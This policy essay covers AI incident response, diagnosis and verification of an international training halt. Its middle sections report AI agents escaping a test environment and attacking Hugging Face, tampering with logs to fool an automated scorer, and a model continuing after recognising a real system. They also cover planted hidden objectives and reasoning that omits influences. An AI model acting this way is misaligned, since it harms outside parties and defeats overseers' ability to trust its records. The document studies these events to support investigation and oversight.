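If halts usually follow incidents, people who want a halt may start to hope for an incident. Elmore's *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* criticises people who do, and argues that the deaths in such an incident would probably achieve nothing, as in her example of the intensive-care patients. *If Anyone Builds It* also advises against "doing nothing and praying for a minor catastrophe".

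The model gives no reason to welcome an incident. Besides doing harm, an incident is bad news about the world, since it raises P(D) from 0.3 to 0.52. The chance that a halt follows is only 30%.

The model's results do not support faking an incident either. Suppose campaigners stage or exaggerate incidents until the chance of an apparent incident is 0.6 whether or not AI is dangerous. The number of halts rises from 1,012 to 1,880, but only 84 of the 868 extra halts are in dangerous futures. Incidents are then equally common in both kinds of future, so they are no longer evidence of whether AI is dangerous. If people found out and became half as likely to respond to any incident, the number of halts in dangerous futures would drop from 480 to 294.

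Fixes that remove the visible failure but leave its cause in place pose a harder problem. In the example, if developers trained dangerous systems to avoid embarrassing incidents without making them safer, and the chance of an incident fell from 0.5 to 0.1, halts in dangerous futures would fall from 480 to 144. Someone might conclude that developers should leave small failures alone so that people keep noticing them.

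But that would mean accepting a definite harm now for the sake of a halt that probably won't come. In the model, the benefit comes from evidence, which an incident can provide without hurting anyone. The attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody, and outsiders learned a great deal from it because OpenAI admitted responsibility and let investigators in. A developer can fix a fault and still keep the faulty version for study, publish what went wrong, and check whether the cause is still there.

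## What research would explain why the system failed?

The response to an incident depends heavily on what people think caused it. If a developer left a gap in one test environment, it can close the gap and carry on. If the behaviour came from training methods that every frontier developer uses, fixing one company's test leaves the problem in everyone else's models, and the case for a halt becomes much stronger. Diagnosis means finding out why an AI system behaved as it did and whether other systems share the cause.

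### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people aboard. A faulty sensor had indicated that the nose was too high, so an automatic system called MCAS had repeatedly pushed it down. A different crew had landed the same plane safely with the same fault the day before, so people could blame the sensor, the airline's maintenance or the pilots. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered airlines to tell pilots how to respond, and let the planes keep flying. That December, its analysts estimated that without a fix the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet.

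A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. China grounded the model the next day, and many other countries soon followed. The FAA did not ground it until 13 March, when satellite tracking data and evidence from the wreckage linked the two crashes. It let the planes return to service on 18 November 2020, after Boeing had changed MCAS to compare readings from two sensors instead of relying on one.

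The design was just as dangerous after the first crash as after the second, but the second crash gave more evidence that the fault lay in the design and not in one plane. China's decision also shows that a government can order a stop before anyone has diagnosed the fault, in which case the diagnosis mainly affects how long the stop lasts.

OpenAI also had something like an early warning. METR reports that on 26 June 2026, agents gained administrator access to an internal store of software packages, where they were already leaving messages for one another. Heavy use by agents caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI investigated, dealt with the vulnerability and let its experiments restart on 7 July. Within a day agents were exchanging messages again, and by 11 July they were attacking Hugging Face.

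OpenAI accidentally tested two possible causes when it removed one weakness and the old messages. The behaviour came back, so neither can have been the whole cause. The company later conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

### How an investigation would work

Investigators first have to preserve the evidence. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan recommend looking at an agent's activity logs, the documentation of the system and the tools it used. To repeat the incident, investigators also need the exact model weights and a copy of the environment in which the agent ran. Security staff may destroy evidence unintentionally. When OpenAI switched to a fresh package store on 6 July, it erased the messages on the earlier board, which might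 have shown how the agents first learned to organise.

Next, investigators reconstruct what happened and in what order, which can be hard even with good logs. The records of the July attack gave approximate start and end times for each agent but no times for individual actions, so METR and Redwood had to estimate when each action happened. Without the order of events, investigators can't tell which agent had an idea first and which ones copied it.

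The investigators can then list rival explanations and look for evidence that separates them. Here are five, applied to the July attack using METR's findings:

| Explanation | Evidence from the July attack | Rerun that would test it | Response if it is the main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human misuse | None: the agents were working on test tasks | Remove the person's request | Control who can use the model |
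| Misconfiguration | Explains how the agents got out, but not why they tried | Close the gap and see whether they look for another | Repair the test |
| Ambiguous instructions | Weak: the instructions allowed only one method, and agents discussed this limit at length | State the limit more clearly | Rewrite the instructions |
| Exploitation of a scoring rule | Strong: the agents wanted a passing score on tasks they could not solve | Make every task solvable | Change the tests, and perhaps the rewards used in training |
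| Misaligned goal | Unsettled | Remove the score and offer other chances to misbehave | Restrict every system that shares the cause |

More than one explanation can be correct. A model that exploits a scoring rule may have learned in training to prioritize scores over what its developers want, which would be a misaligned goal. It would then be important to find out how far the habit extends beyond tests.

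To find out, investigators rerun the incident with one factor changed. Suppose they run 1,000 separate agents under each of four conditions, and count how many try to break out (the figures are invented):

| | Agents can contact one another | Agents are isolated |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | 300 | 120 |
| Solvable tasks | 40 | 30 |

Impossible tasks have the biggest influence on whether agents try to break out, and contact between agents makes that effect much stronger. A developer could truthfully announce that it had found and removed the trigger, but 30 in every 1,000 isolated agents would still try to break out while doing work they could have finished honestly. Those 30 are the ones that matter for a decision about a halt.

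Real reruns would be harder to interpret. If a model misbehaves once in 1,000 runs, 200 reruns have an 82% chance of missing the misbehavior, and investigators would need about 3,000 for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Agents that can talk to each other are also not independent. About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, but a few of them made the discoveries and the rest joined in, so the attack is closer to one observation than to 700. Investigators would have to rerun the whole swarm many times, in a much better sealed environment than the original.

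Finally, researchers test other models for the same cause. METR found that about 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an unreleased research model and about 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released, so the behaviour was not unique to one experimental model. The percentages don't show which model was more prone to it, because they also depend on how many copies of each model OpenAI had launched.

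### What written reasoning can show

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act. This reasoning can show what an agent knew, and it was the main evidence about why the agents attacked. METR found that agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group. That makes an innocent misunderstanding unlikely. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* records that one agent refused to take part after concluding that another agent's activity was malicious, so the situation did not force every copy to behave the same way.

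Written reasoning is much weaker evidence of what a model did not think. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a model changed its answer to match the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. An investigator who finds no hostile plan in the reasoning therefore can't conclude that nothing hostile influenced the behaviour.

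The safest approach is to check the agents' stated reasons against their actions. METR found that at least 20% of the agents in its data showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions. Whenever they explained why, they said they wanted to trick an automated scorer, never people. Cotra's impression that the agents made little effort to be sneaky fits this explanation.

### Six days at OpenAI

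The METR and Redwood investigation is the most detailed outside diagnosis of an AI incident so far. OpenAI agreed to it on 29 July, initially for two days on its premises. It then invited the three investigators back twice because the first sets of data had gaps. They interviewed nine researchers and took no payment, but OpenAI gave them roughly $400,000 worth of model use for the analysis.

OpenAI supplied about 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts with the full written reasoning. The first 285 or so transcripts were a poor sample because OpenAI had found them by searching for signs of intrusion, which would pick out the attackers. For the last visit, OpenAI added every transcript that a simple search linked to the board. The investigators estimate that they eventually had just over 90% of the relevant activity.

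Most importantly, METR and Redwood concluded that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how their test would be scored. Early accounts held that the agents had done it to steal the answers. The Decoder, for example, gave this as the goal when it reported Hugging Face's own forensic analysis. But many of the agents had an impossible task and had already worked out what a correct answer would look like. They believed that a grader would read their records and reject an answer they had not obtained in the permitted way, and they broke in to find a way past this check. OpenAI was not using such a grader.

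Better protection for the answers would stop agents from stealing them, but it wouldn't stop agents from investigating how people judge agents and trying to alter the evidence. Developers depend on that evidence whenever they test a model, including when they decide whether a repair has worked.

The investigation could not settle whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, whether the attack was part of a broader pattern or how the behaviour arose in training, because all three questions were outside its agreed scope. The investigators also couldn't run the research model that made up most of the swarm, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. Nobody could therefore do the reruns, though restricting access may be a sensible way to contain a dangerous model. One researcher mentioned that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which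 might explain why they followed one another's requests, but this was also outside the scope.

The investigators could read only a small part of the material, so they used copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. The copies made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. Sol had also taken part in the attack. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident that they would have caught any.

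OpenAI could redact non-public information, and it removed some details of how the research model was trained and used. The investigators say that nothing important to their conclusions is missing, apart from redactions they mention. A commenter on the forum LessWrong blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and wanted the kind of access and editorial independence that the US National Transportation Safety Board has in plane crash investigations.

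### How the companies investigated themselves

OpenAI published its own account on the same day. It runs to 37 pages, compared with 91 for the outside one, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reported that OpenAI traced the behaviour to May, more than two months before the attack, and concluded that its alignment work had failed as much as its security. The plans in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* therefore include changes to model training and auditing, as well as stronger network protections.

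The same report contains the more comforting claim that the safeguards on OpenAI's public products would have detected the attack as unsafe. This may well be true, but it suggests the narrow remedy of switching those safeguards on during research. METR and Redwood did not check OpenAI's report.

After the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its past security tests for similar cases. It reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet and found the three breaches it disclosed on 30 July. It blamed them on a configuration error.

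TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reports that the three incidents involved six runs, and that the instructions had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet connection. On those figures, about one run in 23,500 led to a breach. But this rate doesn't show how often a model would attack a real system if it had the chance, because many of the runs may have offered no easy way to reach one.

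A model that believes it is in a simulation has a much better excuse than OpenAI's agents had. But that excuse only partly covers Claude Opus 4.7, which, according to TechFeed, continued after recognising that it had probably reached a real system. The configuration error explains how it got there, but a model that respected the purpose of the exercise would have stopped.

Anthropic's review gives better evidence of how widespread the problem was, because Anthropic also counted the runs in which nothing went wrong. OpenAI's review examines the causes in more depth. Both companies have a commercial interest in finding a cause they can fix quickly and would be reluctant to announce misalignment, so a finding of misconfiguration needs more outside scrutiny than one of misalignment.

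### Looking for a hidden aim

Alignment auditing is research on how to discover a model's aims, including those that don't show in ordinary use. Researchers can do this work without an incident because they can build the faulty system themselves.

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then tried to find the problem. The three that could examine the model's internal workings and training data all found the hidden aim. The fourth team failed, having only been able to exchange messages with the model.

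The experiment was small, with four teams and one artificial fault, and a fault that researchers plant may be easier to find than one that develops by itself. It still supports the demand for deep access, because anyone who can only talk to a model after an incident has the same access as the team that failed.

METR's proposal for outside investigations, which The Decoder summarises, would add two methods for tracing a fault to its origin. Investigators could use AI classifiers to search the training data for earlier cases of the same behaviour. They could also retrain a model without some of that data to see whether the behaviour disappears (an ablation test). For the July attack, the obvious period to examine is from May onward, when agents were already using unauthorised message boards in training. If training had rewarded agents that cheated with each other's help, other developers would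 need to check their own training for the same thing.

### Which incidents to investigate

Nobody can investigate every failure this thoroughly, so companies and governments need escalation criteria, rules for deciding which incidents to pass to someone with more authority. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) develops eight checks and applies them to ten incidents. Five qualified for an international response, two for an alert and three for neither.

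The first check is whether AI was a cause. If it was, some events qualify immediately, even if no harm has occurred, such as the theft of a model's weights or a developer's loss of control over a model. Other checks cover severity, spread across borders and near misses. The July attack would probably have qualified immediately as a loss of control.

Existing law is much less sensitive. Gomez and colleagues point out that the EU AI Act and California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, mostly require companies to report incidents only if they cause harm. Under SB 53, even the theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls. It is debatable whether the July attack fits this exception, because METR found that the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer. A company might have to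 know the agents' motive before it could tell whether it had to report the incident.

One of the eight checks has a similar problem, because it groups small incidents by root cause, and someone first has to diagnose each incident, at least roughly. The grouping lets several minor failures together count as a serious one. European rules for banks already require this for computer failures, and it would have been useful at OpenAI, where the access in June, the outage on 4 July and the attack had related causes. A simpler rule would group incidents by what the agents did, such as every attempt to leave a test environment, and postpone the diagnosis.

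### What has to exist beforehand

A full investigation of the kind METR wants could take weeks or months. OpenAI's September pause lasted eleven days, so outsiders starting on the first day would probably not have finished before training resumed. Diagnosis therefore does badly on the lead-time test unless people do most of the preparation in advance.

| Work | Needs the failed system? | When to start |
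|---|---|---|
| Logs that agents cannot alter | No | Before, because nobody can recover lost records later |
| Secure storage for weights, environments and training records | No | Before, so that containing a model doesn't mean losing it as evidence |
| Terms of access for outsiders | No | Before, because negotiation uses up the policy window |
| Auditing methods and trained investigators | No | Before, with practice on models that have planted faults |
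| Reruns and ablation tests | Yes | After, but a sealed place to run them has to be ready |
| Tests of other developers' models | Partly, to identify the suspected cause | After, with access agreed in advance |

Making logs reliable is the most urgent work. At least 7% of the transcripts that METR and Redwood examined contained actions agents had disguised. These were small and obvious tests, but a more careful agent could damage an investigation much more. In October, METR urged developers to protect the tools that record what AI systems do as carefully as they protect critical security systems. This work is useful even if no incident occurs, since companies need accurate records to supervise their agents every day.

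The right of access is harder to arrange. According to Common Dreams, two experts, Arnold and Llerena, note that everyone known to have examined the July attack did so with OpenAI's consent. They want a US federal body that can compel testimony, obtain documents and examine the systems involved. Such a body would matter most for the last step of a diagnosis, because OpenAI can let outsiders study its own models but can't give them access to Anthropic's or Google's. A company that has had no incident has little reason to volunteer access.

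## What research would let rivals check that a halt is kept?

Suppose an AI incident frightens the American and Chinese governments equally, and both would rather stop training frontier models. Each still has to consider what happens if it stops and the other continues in secret. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* recounts that an interviewer asked US Vice President JD Vance whether the United States would consider a pause if the risks became intolerable. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. In Tan's model of the race, the same doubt can keep both players racing even when each would prefer to wait.

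Verification means checking that another party is keeping to a limit. Suppose a halt bars everyone from using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train a model, but lets companies keep running their existing models (inference). To trust this halt, a government needs to know where its rival's AI chips are, how much training they do, and whether the rival is disguising forbidden training as inference.

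### How small a hidden project matters

The H100, an AI chip that Nvidia launched in 2022, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. A run of 10²⁶ operations therefore takes 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days:

| H100-class chips | Time to complete the run |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | About 8 years |
| 10,000 | About 290 days |
| 100,000 | About 29 days |
| 1,000,000 | About 3 days |

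The smallest hidden site worth detecting depends on how long it could operate unnoticed. About 7,900 chips could finish the run in a year, and half as many could finish it in two.

That is slightly too small for satellites to find reliably. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, put the limit at about 10,000 H100s, which draw roughly 10 megawatts and need distinctive cooling equipment. In the test they rely on, an automated classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. At 1,000 chips the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a hotel's, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. They caution that the limit comes from a single public study and that intelligence agencies may do better.

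A state could also split a training run across several sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider a run using 20 data centres with 5,000 chips each. Each site would draw about as much power as 5,500 American homes. Even if splitting the run cost 30% more than using one site, a state determined to cheat could afford it.

Cheaters probably wouldn't need more exotic hiding places, because an ordinary industrial building would be easier to use. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a 100,000-chip run under the sea is technically feasible but unattractive, because the chips would need far too much hands-on maintenance.

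Better algorithms make the problem worse every year, because they reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of ability. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that the requirement falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 a year. If a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ operations when the halt begins, a hidden project that wants to train one within a year needs:

| Start of the hidden run | Chips needed if algorithms improve 3 times a year | Chips needed if they improve 60 times a year |
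|---|---|---|
| When the halt begins | 7,900 | 7,900 |
| One year later | 2,600 | 130 |
| Two years later | 880 | 2 |
| Three years later | 290 | Less than 1 |

Inspectors would have to look for much smaller sites after a year if the slower estimate is right, and counting chips would be almost useless after two years if the faster one is. A halt should slow this progress, since researchers need chips to test their ideas. But Barnett thinks a halt of more than a few months would probably have to restrict some AI research as well.

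A lower legal limit provides a margin of safety. Of the eight proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compare, only four specify a limit, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is the strictest, and proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would monitor clusters larger than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations. If training a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ operations, inspectors could miss a small violation of the 10²⁴ limit and still have time to stop the large one. However, a lower limit would require them to watch far more sites.

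### Tracking chips instead of buildings

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking the chips themselves. The world has tens of thousands of data centres, most of which have no AI chips, but fewer than 20 factories make advanced AI chips. Owners would register each chip and its location, and update the register after every sale. Inspectors would visit the declared sites and check a random sample.

Sampling works well against large thefts. If an operator has secretly removed 500 of 10,000 declared chips, checking 100 random places gives a 99% chance of finding at least one missing. The operator could return the chips before each visit, so inspectors would also need cameras and control over what leaves the building. These measures are fairly intrusive, but inspectors don't have to see any code. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as "currently deployable"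 and notes the precedent of the IAEA's nuclear inspections, though physical inspection is labour-intensive and can't provide continuous monitoring.

A register misses chips that nobody declares. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. They think further work could trace many of the rest, which would still leave about a million unaccounted for. The 7,900 chips in the example are less than 0.04% of the world's stock, so no realistic count of existing chips could rule out a hidden project of that size.

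New chips are much easier to track because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors and only three firms make the specialised memory they need. If governments began recording sales today, the untracked stock would stop growing and gradually become obsolete. If they waited until after an incident, they would have to search for every chip companies had sold in the meantime.

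Chips could eventually report their own location. A chip would answer signals from servers around the world, and each delay would show roughly how far the chip was from that server. The method would reveal very little to a rival, but someone who extracted the chip's secret key could make another machine answer in its place. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a secure version would take two to four years.

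### Looking for undeclared sites

Inspectors can search electricity records for signs of hidden chips, since a data centre uses a lot of power day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. The method also depends on the rival's electricity companies handing over honest records, and a site with its own generator might not appear in them.

Intelligence agencies can intercept communications, recruit informants and break into computers without the rival's permission. But they have good reason to keep their sources secret, so a government may be certain of a violation and still be unable to prove it to others. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* puts the median error of past intelligence estimates of hidden military assets, such as tanks and warheads, at about 15%. Its author expects chips to be easier to count than missiles but doubts that anyone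 could tell whether China had diverted 5% of its chips. Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million chips to Chinese owners, and 5% of those is 56,000. If they were all H100-class, they could complete the run in about 52 days.

Staff may be the weakest point in a secret project. If each employee independently had a 1% chance of reporting it (an invented figure), a project with 200 staff would have an 87% chance of exposure, and one with 20 staff would have an 18% chance. A careful government would choose loyal people and watch them closely, so the real chances could be much lower. Inspectors could also interview researchers regularly and ask why several experts had suddenly left their jobs.

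*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) draws on 18 expert interviews and concludes that whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence are the methods closest to ready. None requires new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work against a state determined to cheat.

### Checking what declared chips do

Once inspectors have found the chips, the surest way to verify a halt is to have the chips switched off. A chip without power can't train anything, and a rival's inspectors can confirm that it is off without seeing any code. But the owners would lose all income from those chips, and hospitals or businesses might depend on the models running on them. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) argues that a halt should preserve the benefits of AI where possible and be reversible once safety is assured.

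If the chips stay on, inspectors could read the code running on them. This also requires no new technology, but it could expose a company's most valuable secrets. Scher and Thiergart point out that governments that let inspectors see more can rely on cruder tools. Most technical research on verification is meant to reduce how much a rival has to see.

Network limits require much less access. In pretraining, thousands of chips exchange huge amounts of data, while a model that answers in text sends very little. Inspectors could therefore divide a data centre into groups of perhaps 128 chips and restrict the connections between groups. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that this could be ready in under a year, though it might prevent companies from offering images or video.

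The method now looks weaker because developers rely more on reinforcement learning, which needs less communication between chips. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* drew on about a week of study and concluded that existing prototypes would hardly slow training, but that stronger versions could probably delay it by at least a year. According to a later note, some of these stronger versions seem workable at short notice. A week's study can't settle the question, and the stronger versions still need to be tested against a skilled opponent.

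Power and network monitoring could help inspectors recognise approved work. They would watch a known task once, with access to its code, and record its pattern of power use and data traffic. They would need to see the code again only if the pattern changed. An operator could try to make forbidden training look like the approved task, even if this slowed the training. Classifiers have distinguished such tasks in past studies, but nobody in those studies was trying to fool them. Scher and Thiergart expect this method to take up to two years.

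Operators could also keep a detailed record of each computing job, and inspectors could rerun randomly chosen parts of the job to check that the results match the record. They would do this in a data centre that both sides trust, and ideally they would learn only whether the record was accurate. But both governments would have to believe that nobody had planted a hidden flaw in the data centre's chips, which could take years of joint work.

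These checks can leave some jobs unexplained, as long as the operator shows that the unexplained chip time is too little for a forbidden run. If the 1.12 million Chinese-owned chips were all H100-class and inspectors could account for 90% of their time, the rest would come to about 3.4 million chip-days a month, enough for more than one forbidden run. If inspectors could account for 99%, it would take nearly nine months to accumulate enough for one.

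Features built into chips could make such checks more precise. A secure processor beside each AI chip could record the chip's work or block forbidden tasks, and both could sit in a case that destroys the chip if anyone opens it. Scher and Thiergart estimate that adding these devices to existing chips would take one to three years, and that designing more secure chips and replacing enough of the old ones would take two to five. Rivals would have to inspect each other's designs for hidden weaknesses. According to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, remote checks might be enough to monitor the new chips, but monitoring existing ones requires inspectors on site.

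### Research and existing models

If a halt also restricts research, a state might develop new methods on a small secret cluster and then use them in permitted training on its declared chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests reviewing the code of declared training for methods not already known. Software could do most of the review, so inspectors wouldn't have to read all the code. Such a review would help detect the use of secret research, though the research itself could continue.

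A halt is far harder to verify once someone has trained a dangerous model. Barnett notes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. The weights of the largest openly available models occupy about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A government that deleted every copy might be unable to prove it. Verification research is therefore most useful if the halt comes before such a model exists.

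### What could be ready in time

Public attention may move on within weeks of an incident, but governments can sometimes reach a simple agreement in five months, as they did with the conventions after Chernobyl. Most of the lead times below are Scher and Thiergart's estimates. For the methods marked "weeks", Scher and Thiergart give "under a year", but these methods need only people, records and existing equipment, so two determined governments could probably start much sooner.

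| Earliest use | Method | What the rival has to allow |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks | Satellites and intelligence | Nothing |
| Weeks | Chip declarations and sales records | Access to commercial records |
| Weeks | Counting chips or switching them off | Entry to data centres |
| Weeks | Inspectors who read code and work logs | Access to nearly everything |
| Under a year | Network limits | Entry and cameras, but no access to code |
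| Up to two years | Permanent monitoring of sites, and power patterns | Continuous monitoring, and brief access to code |
| One to five years | Repeating declared work | Use of code and weights in a trusted data centre |
| One to three years | Secure processors added to existing chips | Physical access to each chip |
| Two to five years | New chips with secure features | Replacement of most existing chips |

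A crude first agreement could use the methods marked "weeks". Each side would declare its large data centres and hand over its records of chip purchases, which inspectors would compare with the manufacturers' sales. The inspectors would switch off most of the chips that had been training frontier models and watch the rest closely. Both sides could also stop building very large data centres, which satellites can see. The blog Continuations argues that even a crude agreement would cause a significant delay, because the next stage of the race depends on adding massive computing capacity.

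Such an agreement would make a large project hard to hide, but inspectors could easily miss one with a few thousand chips, which might need a year or more to finish a dangerous model. *AI Breakout Time* borrows the term "breakout time" from nuclear arms control for the time a cheat needs to get from the permitted level to the dangerous one. A halt can survive imperfect detection if inspectors are likely to find the project within that time. The comparison with uranium has limits, because a better AI system can help build its successor, whereas 25 pounds of enriched uranium do not speed up the enrichment of the next 25.

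If a state expelled the inspectors and switched its declared chips back on, the breakout time would be far shorter. A million chips could complete the run in about three days. The rival would know at once that the agreement had collapsed but would have almost no time to respond. Moving some chips abroad or removing their network equipment might therefore be worth the extra cost.

### Does verification have to come first?

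AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that governments don't need to wait for any of this research. It proposes "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside leading AI companies in each other's countries. They could question staff, enter data centres and read internal messages, code and experiment logs. Companies already collect much of this information, so giving inspectors access could be quick.

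Governments may accept an intrusive halt if the alternative is a catastrophe, though the obvious objection is that no government would let a rival see so much. AI Frontiers replies that the secrets are poorly protected anyway, since employees move between companies and spies can bribe staff or break into networks. It also points out that American and Russian inspectors visited each other's bases for more than two decades to count nuclear warheads.

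This is a good argument for starting a halt with crude tools. But a state that suspects spies have stolen some of its secrets may still refuse to hand over the rest, especially if its models have military uses. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors might have to live on site with limited contact with their own country. Inspecting declared laboratories also reveals little about undeclared ones. AI Frontiers proposes looking for hidden projects by comparing chip sales with declared use, but with perhaps a million chips unaccounted for, this could miss many projects large enough to matter.

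AI Frontiers also expects this kind of inspection to support many years of delay, during which researchers could develop better methods. That seems too optimistic unless the halt also slows algorithmic progress. Even if algorithms improve only threefold a year, a hidden project would need just 880 chips after two years, so these crude inspections would become less effective while researchers were still working on better ones.

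AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests another way to begin, with regulation inside the United States that governments could later extend abroad. American inspectors could practise on American companies, which are much less able than a foreign state to hide a project. This would give the United States tested methods to offer, though it would not remove the fear that China was continuing AI development.

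So a short halt does not need verification first if the governments involved are frightened enough to open their laboratories. Verification matters much more if they are less frightened or want the halt to last. Preparing it in advance would mean that more kinds of incidents could lead to a halt, because a government that would not let inspectors read its code might accept a sealed device that reveals only whether a limit has been broken.

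The work on secure processors and a trusted data centre should start before any incident because it has a long lead time. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* dates the field to a paper published a month before GPT-3, about six years ago, yet Baker and colleagues found that many of the technologies still had to be built or tested against serious attempts to cheat. Governments could begin recording chip sales now at fairly low cost. They could also hold trial inspections at volunteer companies, with one team trying to hide a training run and another trying to find it.

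## Which policy proposals need to be ready before an incident?

Inspectors can only enforce limits that someone has written down. Policy windows are short, and few officials would know how to define a frontier model or which agency could restrict one. They would probably pick an existing proposal that looked workable, even if someone could write a better one in six months.

Chatham House, a foreign-policy institute in London, finds that crises more often activate existing mechanisms than create new ones. In one of its examples, the United States led the drafting of an amendment to the ozone treaty to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of greenhouse gases, years before enough governments would accept it. The draft was ready when the politics changed, and governments agreed on the Kigali Amendment in 2016. No disaster prompted that agreement, so it is better evidence that having a draft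 ready saves time than that a crisis leads governments to adopt one.

A bill that is ready before an incident can still be a bad one. By the end of 2026, people in Washington had written at least two very different bills, and a legislator who wanted to act within a week of an incident could have used either. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) describes the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. It would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced development until comprehensive federal rules were in place. The other was an industry draft that Anthropic's lobbyists promoted in October. It would override certain state laws and, in most cases, let the government block a model only if it posed imminent catastrophic harm.

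### What makes a draft usable

Chatham House sets three conditions for an "off-the-shelf" agreement. Its core has to be fixed in advance, including the main obligations, the wording and an outline of how compliance will work. The rest has to be modular, so that governments can choose the parts that suit the crisis and amend them later. Governments also have to be able to enforce the agreement through existing bodies.

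An AI agreement might have separate parts on reporting incidents, withdrawing a dangerous model and capping new training. If terrorists used a model to design a virus, governments might activate only the parts on reporting and withdrawal. If a model escaped from its developer, they might activate all three.

This flexibility is a drawback for anyone who wants a halt, because governments in a hurry could adopt only the part on reporting, much as they did after Chernobyl.

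Chatham House also wants each government to prepare emergency powers that take effect automatically when an event meets a predefined trigger. Officials could then demand data from companies and impose temporary restrictions, subject to the courts and strict transparency rules. Chatham House concedes that using any prepared measure still depends on political will at the time.

### Is the meaning of an event fixed within three days?

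Some people who prepare for warning shots want public statements ready as well as laws. They claim that leading news outlets largely determine within 48 to 72 hours whether people see an event as one company's failure or as a problem with AI in general. They cite the communications scholars Shanto Iyengar and Robert Entman, but neither scholar's best-known work supports that time frame.

In the experiments behind *Is Anyone Responsible?* (1991), Iyengar showed people television news that presented a social problem through either individual cases or its wider context. Viewers who saw individual cases were generally less likely to hold society or the government responsible, although the effect varied by issue. The experiments did not measure how soon a way of telling the story becomes hard to change.

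Entman compared how American news outlets covered the Soviet shootdown of a Korean passenger plane in 1983 and the US Navy's shootdown of an Iranian one in 1988. The outlets mostly treated the first as a moral outrage and the second as a technical mistake. The comparison shows that similar events can take on very different meanings, but it doesn't establish a three-day limit either.

The attack on Hugging Face doesn't fit the claim well. After the break-in became public, OpenAI took four days to realise that its own agents were probably responsible, and METR revised the accepted account of the agents' motive more than a month later. People also changed their minds about the Boeing 737 MAX more than four months after the first crash.

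An early explanation probably helps, because journalists need someone to quote. But a campaigner who announces on the second day that a model escaped on purpose may have to retract the claim if investigators find a configuration error in the logs. It would be safer to prepare background material on what such an incident could mean and which evidence would settle the question.

### The main proposals of 2026

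| Proposal | What triggers it | What it limits | Who enforces it | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *How to pace the US frontier* | A government order | Computing power for improving models, or the use of recent models in AI research | Outside auditors inside the companies | US frontier developers |
| *AI 2040: Plan A* | A US–Chinese agreement | Large training runs, with superintelligence delayed to 2040 | Governments, through chip tracking and audits | The owners of nearly all AI chips |
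| MIRI's draft treaty | The size of a training run | Training above a fixed amount of computation, and some research | An international body | States, led by the US and China |
| Amodei's five principles | A new frontier model, or a capability threshold | Unsafe training and use, and early use of a model to build its successor | A US agency and licensed evaluators | US frontier developers |
| Altman and Brockman's ceiling | A capability threshold | Further progress without proven safeguards | Nobody named | All frontier developers, by agreement |

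Most of these rules apply once a model reaches a threshold of capability or computing power, whether or not anything has gone wrong. An incident could persuade legislators to pass them, but they would not cover a model below the threshold, even if it had caused an incident.

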